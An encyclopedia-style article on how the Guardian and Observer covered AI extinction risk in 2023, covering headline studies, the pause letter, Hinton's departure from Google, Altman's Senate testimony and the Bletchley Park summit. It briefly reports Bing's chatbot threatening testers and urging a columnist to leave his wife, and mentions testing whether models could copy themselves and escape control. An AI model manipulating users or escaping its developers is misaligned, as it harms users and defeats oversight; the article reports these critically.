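# How the Guardian and the Observer covered AI risk in 2023

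## The two newspapers and the growth of their AI coverage

In 2023, warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) might wipe out humanity became front-page news in Britain. The Guardian, a national daily, and the Observer, its Sunday sister paper, reported the warnings, commented on them and published writers who dismissed them as hype. The year began with excitement over the chatbot ChatGPT. In the spring, prominent researchers and executives signed public warnings, and in November the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

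A few terms recur in the coverage. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future, roughly as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002. Worries about existential risk from AI usually involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at any intellectual task. They also involve a failure of alignment, which is the work of making an AI system act on the intentions and values that people want it to have. The distraction argument, made by doubters, holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination by automated systems. Some critics also suspected AI companies of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation to its advantage.

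### The papers and their staff

In 2023 Guardian Media Group owned both papers. The group's owner, the Scott Trust, exists to protect the Guardian's finances and editorial independence. The Observer was founded in 1791 and the Guardian in 1821. The group bought the Observer in 1993 and sold it to Tortoise Media, a digital news company, in 2025. In 2023 each paper had its own editor, but they shared a website, and researchers who count articles tend to include the Observer's in the Guardian's total.

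Both newspapers stood left of centre. *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’* (Roe and Perkins, 2023), a study of British headlines, classes the Guardian as left wing, based on a survey that asked people to place newspapers on a left-to-right scale. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation from the London School of Economics, calls the Guardian centre-left.

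News reports in the two papers carry a reporter's name and are supposed to leave out the reporter's opinions. Unsigned editorials, headed "The Guardian view" or "The Observer view", give the paper's own position. Signed opinion pieces, by staff columnists or outsiders, express only their writers' views, and editors publish many that they disagree with, so a Guardian opinion piece that mocks the fear of AI doesn't show that the paper shares that view. None of the counts below gives separate figures for the Guardian's news reports, editorials and opinion pieces.

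Alex Hern was the Guardian's UK technology editor in 2023 and wrote TechScape, a weekly newsletter with more room for explanation and argument than a news story. Dan Milmo, the global technology editor, wrote many of the paper's news stories about AI risk. The following account relies mostly on academic studies, primary documents and authors' own websites rather than the newspapers' pages.

### ChatGPT and Bing

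OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, with a free basic version. Users type in a question or request, and the chatbot answers in fluent prose. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT could draft emails, write computer code and keep up a conversation. It also stated falsehoods confidently, because a plausible continuation of a text is not always true. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024), a study of newspaper headlines, describes ChatGPT as the fastest-growing consumer application in history, with 100 million monthly users after two months.

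In February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, put a similar chatbot into its search engine, Bing, and let a limited number of people try it. In long conversations it called itself Sydney, an internal code name, and insulted and threatened some testers. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. In response, Microsoft capped the length of conversations. The chatbot carried out none of its threats, and what it wrote was weak evidence of a desire or a plan, since a model trained on human writing, much of it fiction, can produce a lovelorn or menacing character. But newspapers now had an example of a large company releasing a system that behaved in ways the company had not expected.

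### How much they published

Roe and Perkins searched the Lexis news database for British articles with AI, ChatGPT, OpenAI, Bard (Google's chatbot) or a related term in the headline. They covered 1 January to 30 May 2023 and kept 671 headlines. The Guardian supplied 97, fewer than the Independent, the Telegraph or the Times. Its monthly count went from 7 in January to 21 in February, 19 in March, 21 in April and 29 in May. Across all outlets the count rose from 38 in January to 195 in May, about fivefold. (In their conclusion Roe and Perkins call the rise threefold, but their monthly figures bear out the larger number.)

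The Guardian's count tripled in February, the month the Bing chatbot launched. Somewhat surprisingly, it then stayed flat through March and April, even though a widely reported open letter in late March called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. It did not rise again until May. The numbers are so small that a handful of headlines would change the pattern, so the flat period may mean very little.

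Sanguinetti and Palomo found far more Guardian headlines than Roe and Perkins did. They gathered 1,682 online headlines about AI from ten European and American papers, covering the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The Guardian had 54 headlines in the first half-year and 4.93 times as many in the second, or about 266. Roe and Perkins left out December, but that can explain only part of the gap between 266 and their 97. More of it probably comes from differences in searching, because Sanguinetti and Palomo used Muck Rack, a media database, and also searched for the names of image generators such as Midjourney. Neither figure should be taken as the true size of the Guardian's coverage. The growth is more certain, since both pairs of researchers found that the Guardian's count rose by a factor of four or five, though they measured from different starting points.

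The Guardian already had people writing about AI when ChatGPT arrived, with 54 earlier headlines, whereas some regional papers went from almost no coverage to a great deal. The Manchester Evening News, for example, multiplied its headline count by 27.

AI coverage grew at a similar rate on other large news sites. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the Guardian's. The group's monthly average rose from 132 articles in the half-year before ChatGPT's release to 842 in the half-year after.

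### What the headlines were about

Roe and Perkins read their 671 headlines and sorted them by hand into six themes, with a remainder that fitted none.

| Theme | Guardian headlines | Share of Guardian headlines | Share across all outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 36 | 37% | 26% |
| Impending danger | 31 | 32% | 37% |
| Negative capabilities | 14 | 14% | 11% |
| Experiment | 6 | 6% | 4% |
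| Positive capabilities | 5 | 5% | 13% |
| Humour | 5 | 5% | 4% |
| Unclassified | 0 | 0% | 5% |

"Explanation" covers neutral accounts of what a product is or does, such as a Guardian headline about Snapchat opening its chatbot to every user. "Impending danger" covers strongly worded headlines about future damage. "Negative capabilities" covers misuse, errors and failures, such as a chatbot's false claim that a mayor had gone to prison for bribery.

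On these figures, the Guardian was less alarming than most of its rivals. Its share of AI headlines in the danger category was 32%, compared with 50% for the Daily Star and 47% for the Times. Only the Daily Mail, with about thirty headlines in the sample, had a lower share. The Guardian had the largest share of explanatory headlines of any outlet. It stood out most for its lack of good news, with five headlines in five months presenting AI as doing something useful, the lowest share of any outlet.

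The danger category is much wider than existential risk. For example, Roe and Perkins cite a Daily Mail headline about AI threatening a quarter of jobs. Many of the 31 Guardian headlines are therefore probably about employment or other social disruption, and the number about extinction must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

Roe and Perkins also suggest that the Guardian leaned towards the ethics of AI, citing its share of headlines about AI's negative capabilities. Their table supports this only weakly, because the Independent (19%) and the Daily Mail (23%) both had higher shares, and a headline about a chatbot's mistake need not be about ethics.

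The study has other limits. Editors write headlines to attract readers, and a headline can misrepresent its article. Hand coding depends on the coders' judgement, and Roe and Perkins publish no measure of how often two coders agreed. They merged Sunday titles with their dailies, so the Observer has no figure of its own. They stopped collecting on 30 May, the day the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The study therefore misses any response the Guardian and the Observer printed afterwards.

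Sanguinetti and Palomo tried to measure tone differently, using an "AI anxiety" index that combines nine features of a headline. These include whether AI is the grammatical agent, whether it is described as doing something only people do, and whether the headline uses the future tense, is phrased as a question or mentions a threat such as an AI uprising. Over the full year the Guardian had the second-highest score of the ten papers, behind the Manchester Evening News. Its score fell by 6.23% after ChatGPT's release, while the score for the five regional papers as a group rose by 61%. Sanguinetti and Palomo attributed the Guardian's high ranking partly to its critical opinion articles by well-known names and partly to headlines written for clicks and search engines.

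It is unclear how far the index can be trusted. Some of its nine features, such as pronouns and readability, have more to do with selling an article than with fear. A newspaper could score high by addressing its readers as "you" and asking them questions. The features are also only loosely related to each other. They scored 0.587 on the standard measure of internal consistency, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

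Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of articles across the 18 sites with at least one danger-related expression rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT to 44.8% after. Two annotators then read 400 danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones; the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the change came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud, but sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled. Ryazanov and colleagues give no separate result for the Guardian, so its articles may have changed less than the average.

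### Counting existential risk

Horváthová searched the LexisNexis database for British newspaper articles published from the day of ChatGPT's release to 30 May 2023 that combined AI with words such as "extinction", "existential risk", "apocalypse", "rogue" or "superintelligence". She found 423 articles, and 196 remained after she removed those that used the words by coincidence. These came from 33 newspapers, and the weekly numbers peaked in May.

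The Guardian, including the Observer, published 30 of the 196 existential-risk articles. Only the Daily Mail (32) and the Independent (31) published more; the Times had 19 and the Telegraph 14. The Guardian's 15% share is almost exactly its share of the AI headlines in Roe and Perkins's sample, so it does not seem to have given existential risk unusual emphasis. The Daily Mail might have, with 16% of the existential-risk articles against about 5% of the headlines, but the comparison is rough because the two searches worked differently.

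The count of thirty articles in six months is also generous, because Horváthová found that most of the 196 mentioned existential risk only in passing and few made it their main topic. They ranged from endorsing the warnings to criticising them, and the one Guardian article among the five she chose for close reading is an opinion piece against them. She says she is left-wing and opposes talk of distant apocalypse. These views affect her reading of the articles more than her totals, but the cut from 423 to 196 depended on her judgement.

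Both papers had covered the subject before. Nerlich (2023) searched the Nexis database on 8 June 2023 for "existential risk" together with AI, and reported the results in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a post on a University of Nottingham blog. She found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005, with a clear upturn from about 2017. Around 200 came from British newspapers, the first in 2007.

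Several of the pieces she quotes appeared in the Guardian or on its website, so readers who followed the subject would have recognised much of the 2023 coverage. In January 2015 the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt argued there that simple programs running at enormous scale could become an existential risk without being clever, much as a virus is dangerous without thinking. In June 2016 Tim Adams interviewed Bostrom, who had compared humanity before an "intelligence explosion" to small children playing with a bomb. A 2017 report covered a call by Elon Musk and 115 other specialists for a ban on autonomous weapons, and a 2020 article introduced the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who considers unaligned AI a more likely cause of existential catastrophe than climate change.

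The usual point of comparison for AI coverage is *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), a study from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford that analysed eight months of reporting in six British outlets. The Guardian was one of the six, according to *Making Robots Public* (2019), Wolfson College's notice for a talk by Brennen. The coverage was largely about business. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that nearly 60% of the articles were prompted by industry products, initiatives or announcements, and that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from academia. Company executives were therefore prominent in British AI reporting well before some of them began to warn of extinction.

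Brennen and his co-authors also found a political divide, with left-leaning outlets focusing on ethics and discrimination and right-leaning ones on economics and geopolitics. Roe and Perkins found little sign of this divide in 2023, though they acknowledge that their sample may have been too small and their period too short. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) presents both findings together, but its own comparison of left and right covers only American outlets. The quantitative evidence does not settle how far the Guardian's politics shaped its treatment of AI risk that year.

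Fewer counts are available for the months after May. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, studied 240 British newspaper articles from 13 March to 31 December 2023 that had "generative AI" or a close variant in the headline or opening. The search was narrow and gives no figure for the Guardian alone. The articles used more positive words than negative ones but gave much more space to concerns than to benefits. They tended to describe benefits vaguely and concerns in specific terms. The two main concerns were misinformation and AI as an existential threat.

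## The warnings of March to May 2023

Between late March and the end of May 2023, well-known researchers and executives issued a series of public warnings about advanced AI. They agreed that the technology could do enormous harm, but they wanted quite different responses to it.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March that reached the news a week later. The institute is a non-profit whose founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped start Skype. On 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. The number of signatures eventually passed 30,000.

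The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Very few companies could hope to build such systems. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules, checked by independent auditors and strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The signatories also wanted lasting changes, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

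The letter's signatories expressed their fears as questions, asking whether people should let machines flood the public with propaganda, whether they should automate away all the jobs, and whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. The letter does not forecast disaster, and the word "extinction" does not appear in its main text.

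The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), published on 31 March, explained that the institute's staff had written the letter after consulting several experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Most signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. The staff also admitted that pranksters had added false names after someone shared the letter on social media too early.

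Much of the rest replies to objections. Critics had asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and the staff suggested a limit on the computation used to train a model, because researchers treat that as a fair proxy for its power. Some feared that other countries would catch up, and the staff answered that six months was too short for that. They conceded that they might be wrong to expect AGI sooner than many people had thought, but said the consequences would be profound if they were right. They also conceded that the wider reforms would take longer than six months, which left unclear what should happen when the pause ended.

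Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, made the case for the letter in an article on 2 April. According to a summary by his research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI has much to offer humanity* (2023), he warned that companies had let loose systems with abilities beyond human capacity. He also explained why hundreds of prominent researchers had signed, and argued that governments must step in if the big technology firms refused to see the risks. The centre credits the Guardian, but the article probably ran in the Observer, because 2 April was a Sunday, when only the Observer appears in print.

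Russell was hardly neutral, since he had advised on the letter. The centre's wording of the point about abilities beyond human capacity is also imprecise. GPT-4 outdid most people at some tasks, such as writing competent prose in seconds, but failed at others that people find easy.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, 2025) notes that no pause followed. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute published a press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). It credited the letter with starting "the global conversation about AI risk" and listed what had happened since, including hearings in the US Congress and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. The claim about starting the conversation is generous, since Nerlich found many earlier British articles on the subject. The list also does not show that the letter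 caused any of these developments.

### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May the New York Times published an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton explained why he had left Google. Hinton, then 75, had done much of the early work on neural networks, the mathematical models underlying ChatGPT and similar systems, and newspapers often called him the godfather of AI. He had not signed the pause letter because he didn't want to criticise Google or other companies while he was still a Google employee. After leaving, he wrote on Twitter that Google had "acted very responsibly" and that he had left so he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023).

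Hinton named several dangers. Two of them, fake content and job losses, came from AI that did roughly what its users wanted. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, quotes his fear that ordinary people would "not be able to know what is true anymore", and gives recent examples of fakes, such as a picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket. Hinton also said that AI was taking away "the drudge work" and "might take away more than that".

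Hinton's fear of losing control was closer to existential risk. He told the New York Times that AI systems often learn unexpected behaviour from the vast amounts of data they analyse, and that this becomes more serious once people let them run code they have written themselves. In March he had told CBS that computers might soon come up with ideas for improving themselves. He thought companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". This comes close to the pause letter's request, but he set no fixed period and proposed no way to enforce it.

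He had also shortened his estimate of how much time was left. He told CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 years or less. By the end of May he was saying that AI programs might outperform their creators in only five years, MPR News reported in *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI*. He compared the AI of 2018 with that of 2023 and projected the same improvement forward. Such an extrapolation can't establish a date, and his own estimate changed a lot in under three months.

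Journalists could choose which of these dangers to stress. Prakash's headline was about "bad actors", meaning people who misuse AI, while Nerlich cites a report in the Independent on 2 May for Hinton's warning about existential risk. The wording of the warnings also began to overlap. DW attributed the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" to Hinton, who hadn't signed the pause letter in which it appears word for word.

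### Sam Altman before the Senate

Two weeks later, on 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), contains relatively little about extinction. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman discussed jobs in his reply.

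Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI who was testifying beside Altman, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He said this could happen in many ways but did not describe any.

Asked for concrete proposals, Altman recommended a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including one for whether they could copy themselves and escape their developers' control, and independent experts would audit the results. In a later answer he said that the models of 2023 did not need a licensing agency, but that he wanted one for what would come as companies moved towards AGI. Marcus also favoured an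 agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed one, preferring existing regulators and rules for particular uses of AI.

Senator Josh Hawley asked whether the signatories of the pause letter were right. Altman replied that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. The company was already doing roughly what the letter asked for with its next major model, but Altman still rejected the request. "I think the frame of the letter is wrong," he said, arguing that developers should hold models to safety standards instead of pausing for a fixed period, and asking what anyone would do when the six months were up. Marcus, who had signed, said he took the letter "spiritually, not literally" and was more concerned with delaying the release of new systems than their training.

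Senators found it odd to hear a company ask for regulation, and some distrusted the request. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, fearing that heavy requirements would "keep out the little players" and achieve nothing else. Altman had just raised a similar danger, saying that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that small companies and open-source projects needed room. This answers only part of the worry, because a licence that applies above a certain level of capability would spare a small company at first but hinder it as soon as it came close to catching up. Hawley thought that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, and preferred to let injured people sue.

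Marcus, no admirer of OpenAI, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to anyone sitting next to him.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. In one 22-word sentence, the signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make it easier to discuss the most severe risks, and to let experts see how many of their colleagues took them seriously.

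The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, public figures such as Bill Gates, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), no leaders of Meta, Facebook's owner, had signed. The center confirmed every signature by email or personal contact, avoiding the false names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute.

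The sentence contains no probability, date or account of how AI might kill everyone. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely could sign it if they believed that even a small chance of losing everything deserves attention. The center went further in the heading of its press release, calling the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War".

The Guardian kept closer to the statement. It published Geneva Abdul's *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts* (2023) the same day. The headline keeps the wording about priority and attributes the claim to experts. In the passage that Nerlich quotes, Abdul gives the statement in full, says that hundreds of executives and academics had signed it, and sets it "amid growing concerns over regulation" and the risks of the technology. The only signatories she singles out there are the chief executives of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic,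 whereas the press release began with Hinton and Bengio. The choice is understandable, because academics had warned about AI for years and it was stranger to hear the people building it say that it might end human life.

### Why company heads signed

*Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) pointed out that executives of the major AI companies had not signed the pause letter. Much of the difference lies in what the companies would have had to give up. Signing the statement committed them to nothing, and the licensing that Altman proposed would have brought expense and delay but let OpenAI continue. A pause would have stopped their most important work, and it would have hurt OpenAI most, since rivals with weaker models could have gone on improving them up to the level of GPT-4. The institute believed that the companies might privately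 welcome a pause if all their competitors joined in, but none was going to stop alone.

Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, remarked that the new letter's 22 words left little room for more nuance, but that it no longer called for a pause. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, defended the brevity, saying that in a longer text the main message can get lost and people "might object to small details". He hoped that others would now work out policies. Meyer thought the lack of detail attracted executives because it let them advertise the power of their technology without limiting what they could do next.

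Hendrycks's and Meyer's explanations are compatible. The organisers left out policy to gather as many names as possible, which also made the statement safe for companies to sign. The list of names is therefore poor evidence of support for any particular measure. Bengio, who had backed the pause, and Altman, who had rejected it, both signed.

### Suspicions of marketing

Some journalists suspected that the warnings were meant to promote AI companies' products. The Los Angeles Times recalled a March column in which Brian Merchant argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power served a marketing strategy for someone in Altman's position. It also reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had suggested the publicity might be connected with executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then had a say when legislators wrote it. Kantrowitz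 called the center's funding opaque, and the center did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions about it.

Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) collected harsher reactions. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, dismissed the statement as "a 'look at me' by software people" and said that global warming and nuclear weapons were the real dangers. According to Meyer, the linguist Emily Bender, whose work the Future of Life Institute had cited in the pause letter, wrote that people should worry about the harm companies were already doing in the name of AI.

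The accusation that the warnings were marketing fits some signatories better than others. A chief executive may well gain if customers and investors believe that his product is powerful enough to be dangerous. But Hinton had just given up a job at one of the companies concerned. Bill McKibben, an environmental campaigner who also signed, told Meyer that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier and that he hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time. Musk's support for the pause letter raised the opposite suspicion, that he wanted to hold OpenAI back, because journalists soon reported that he was backing a competitor to ChatGPT. None of this shows whether the risk is real, since people can profit from true warnings too.

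Hendrycks replied to the complaint that the signatories were neglecting present harms. MPR News quotes him listing bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the urgent risks and saying that "Societies can manage multiple risks at once". He said it would be reckless to attend only to present harms, and also reckless to ignore them. The Future of Life Institute had said much the same in March about its own letter. Both replies concern what a society can manage rather than what newspapers choose to cover, so they do not settle the distraction argument. They also do not address the suspicion about companies' motives.

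Nerlich found that by 8 June the Times was reporting that the United States would join British prime minister Rishi Sunak's planned summit on "existential" AI risk.

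## The Bletchley Park summit and the last months of 2023

When Sunak announced the summit in June, his government's policy on AI was about ten weeks old and dealt mostly with other things.

### From the white paper to the summit

The UK Government set out its policy in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which ministers presented to Parliament on 29 March 2023, just as the pause letter was making news. They proposed no new regulator and, at first, no new laws. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, to the uses of AI in their own fields. They would have no legal duty to do so, though ministers expected to add one later. Ministers argued that legislating too early would burden businesses.

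The government already planned to monitor existential risk before the spring warnings. In a box about risk assessment in the white paper, ministers proposed a central team to watch for dangers that no single regulator covered, and their examples of "high impact but low probability" risks included existential risks from AGI. They also wrote there that a pro-innovation approach involves tolerating some risk.

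On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists disinformation, national security and "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. The safety measures they discussed were voluntary. Six days later all three executives' names appeared on the extinction statement.

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), says the executives also told Sunak that Britain could lead an international summit. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had already suggested a summit in London, but on the ethical use of AI. It also thought many of the hopes and fears about the technology at the time were "out of kilter with reality".

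In June the government also turned its AI taskforce towards safety and put Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter, in charge. Ministers had set aside £100 million for the taskforce in the spring to build British expertise in large AI models and encourage people to use them. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In her University of Nottingham post, Nerlich notes that many newspapers were meanwhile carrying a warning from one of Sunak's advisers that AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within two years.

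The timing is consistent with three executives having talked the prime minister into all this, but others were pressing him too. Ritchie and colleagues describe a Conservative MP, Damian Collins, citing the pause letter in the Commons and arguing that companies should have to prove their systems safe. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones dismissed the white paper's approach as "toothless exhortation". Like Sunak, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, took up the language of extinction. She repeated the extinction statement's warning to the European Parliament in September, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out in a critical review of research on existential risk from AI.

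### Sunak's case

Sunak set out his reasons in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), which he gave at the Royal Society on 26 October. He began with misuse, saying that AI might help people build chemical or biological weapons and that criminals could use it for fraud and cyberattacks. He then turned to "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity loses control of a superintelligent system, and read out the extinction statement. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had to act, because the consequences would be so serious and the technology's own developers were warning of them.

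Sunak proposed research and testing. Only the companies were checking their models for danger, he said, and "we should not rely on them marking their own homework". But he refused to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. The two positions are compatible if testing comes first and law follows. In the meantime, the government could examine a model only if its maker agreed. Sunak said the companies had already trusted Britain with "privileged access" to their models.

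Journalists emphasised different parts of the speech. *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023), an online report by the radio station LBC, opened with the extinction statement as though the words were Sunak's own. In the Spectator, Heale's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) suggested that "Dr Doom" was a fitting nickname for parts of the speech. City AM, a London business paper, put Sunak's refusal to hurry regulation in its headline, *Rishi Sunak: UK shouldn't 'rush to regulate' AI despite dossier of dangers*. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* emphasised both his reassurance and the views of experts who thought he still paid too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to present harms.

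Some academics doubted that anyone could see far enough ahead to plan for such things. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), the engineer Lionel Tarassenko replied to Sunak that extrapolation is very inexact and often does no better than chance. This is a fair objection to confident dates for superintelligence but a weaker one to Sunak's argument, because Sunak conceded that the outcome was unlikely and based his case on how bad it would be.

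### The Guardian on who benefits

Academic work on press coverage of the summit is scarce. Roe and Perkins stopped collecting coverage in May, as did Horváthová. Graves-Sandriman continued to the end of December, but her narrow search for "generative AI" could easily have missed a story about "AI safety" at Bletchley Park.

Horváthová does cite one Guardian article from the eve of the summit, Johana Bhuiyan's "How the UK's emphasis on apocalyptic AI risk helps business", which ran on 31 October in the technology section rather than among the opinion columns. Horváthová cites it to show that emphasising apocalyptic risk could benefit AI companies and, in turn, the British economy.

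The argument can hold even if everyone involved is sincere. A government that talks mostly about systems nobody has built yet can look serious about danger without regulating today's products. Companies escape new rules and gain a reputation for building something momentous, and the country becomes an attractive place for them to invest. Sunak had made the point about investment himself five days earlier, when he told the Royal Society that "the future of AI is safe AI" and promised that leading the world in it would attract jobs and investment.

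Others were more suspicious. On the day of Sunak's speech, the Financial Times published a letter, quoted by Horváthová, in which Lewis Liu described the leading AI companies as "the ones shouting 'fire' in an empty theatre" and also the ones arriving with the fire engine. Liu was complaining about regulatory capture, in which companies benefit from helping to write the rules. The point about British policy is slightly different, because companies can also benefit from having no rules.

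A good reply to both is that fear of extreme risks is also the main argument for regulating the biggest developers in particular. Ritchie and colleagues describe proposals from 2023 for "frontier" regulation, which would apply only to the few companies training the most powerful models. OpenAI and Google would have borne most of the cost, though critics feared that the proposals would still concentrate power. Whether apocalyptic talk helps the leading companies therefore depends on whether binding rules follow. Britain had introduced none by the time of the summit, and Sunak had just said that he was in no hurry to regulate, which makes the headline's claim fairly persuasive for Britain in 2023.

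The Guardian's technology section carried a sceptical reading of the government's motives before the summit began. This was a single article, so it doesn't show how the Guardian as a whole, or the Observer, treated the summit.

### What the signatories agreed

On 1 November, the first day of the summit, the UK Government (2023) announced a "world-first agreement" among the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. Some Conservatives had opposed inviting China, while Sunak's advisers thought an agreement without it would mean much less.

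The UK Government published the text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its signatories said the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or loss of control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said it was necessary and urgent to address bias, privacy and fairness. The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the text. A reader who knew the summit only from headlines about the end of humanity might have found the declaration surprisingly mild.

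In the declaration's firmest wording, the signatories "resolve" to cooperate in identifying and understanding the risks of frontier AI, to act on them "as appropriate", to support an international network of safety research and to keep talking. They looked forward to meeting again in 2024. They also agreed that each country would build its own risk-based policies, and accepted that these might differ.

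The governments that signed the declaration asked less of companies. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, but only encouraged those developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The declaration contains no licences, penalties or limits on training, and no government promised to pass a law. The summit produced neither the licensing agency that Altman had asked the Senate for nor the government intervention that the pause letter's signatories had asked for if companies would not stop.

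A smaller group went further on the second day. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a discussion among ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies or divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China did not take part. The participants agreed that models need testing before and after release, and that governments had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders did some of the testing. The rest of the document is mostly about how governments "plan" to invest in testing, share results where it is safe, and develop common standards. The companies did not commit to withholding a model that failed the tests.

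Sunak described the result more grandly in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), calling the testing plan a "landmark agreement" and predicting that the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". He could point to some solid but modest results, none of which had existed a year earlier. Bengio would lead an international scientific report on AI risk, and South Korea and France would host further summits. The government told the UK Parliament that it had also encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies.

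That evening Sunak interviewed Elon Musk in front of an audience. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the interview as a fitting end to the summit because both events brought long-term risks to the front of the discussion and caused controversy. It calls the summit a substantive contribution to AI governance but is less sure about the interview.

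Labour, unlike the sceptics, criticised the government for doing too little. Peter Kyle, its technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" who had told the public of risks that "could end our way of life" and then declined to legislate. Kyle wanted binding requirements for companies developing powerful AI. In February 2024 the government accepted that every country would eventually need such requirements. Labour promised them in its manifesto and won the 2024 election, but Ritchie and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that the promised law had not arrived.

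### Who could control an AI company

Three other events in these weeks showed how much power governments and boards had over AI companies.

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, two days before the summit. It covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as extreme risks. It required American developers of models more advanced than any then in existence to tell the government about their training runs and safety test results. Reporting was compulsory, unlike anything agreed at Bletchley Park, but developers did not need permission to train or release a model. A later president could also revoke the order, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

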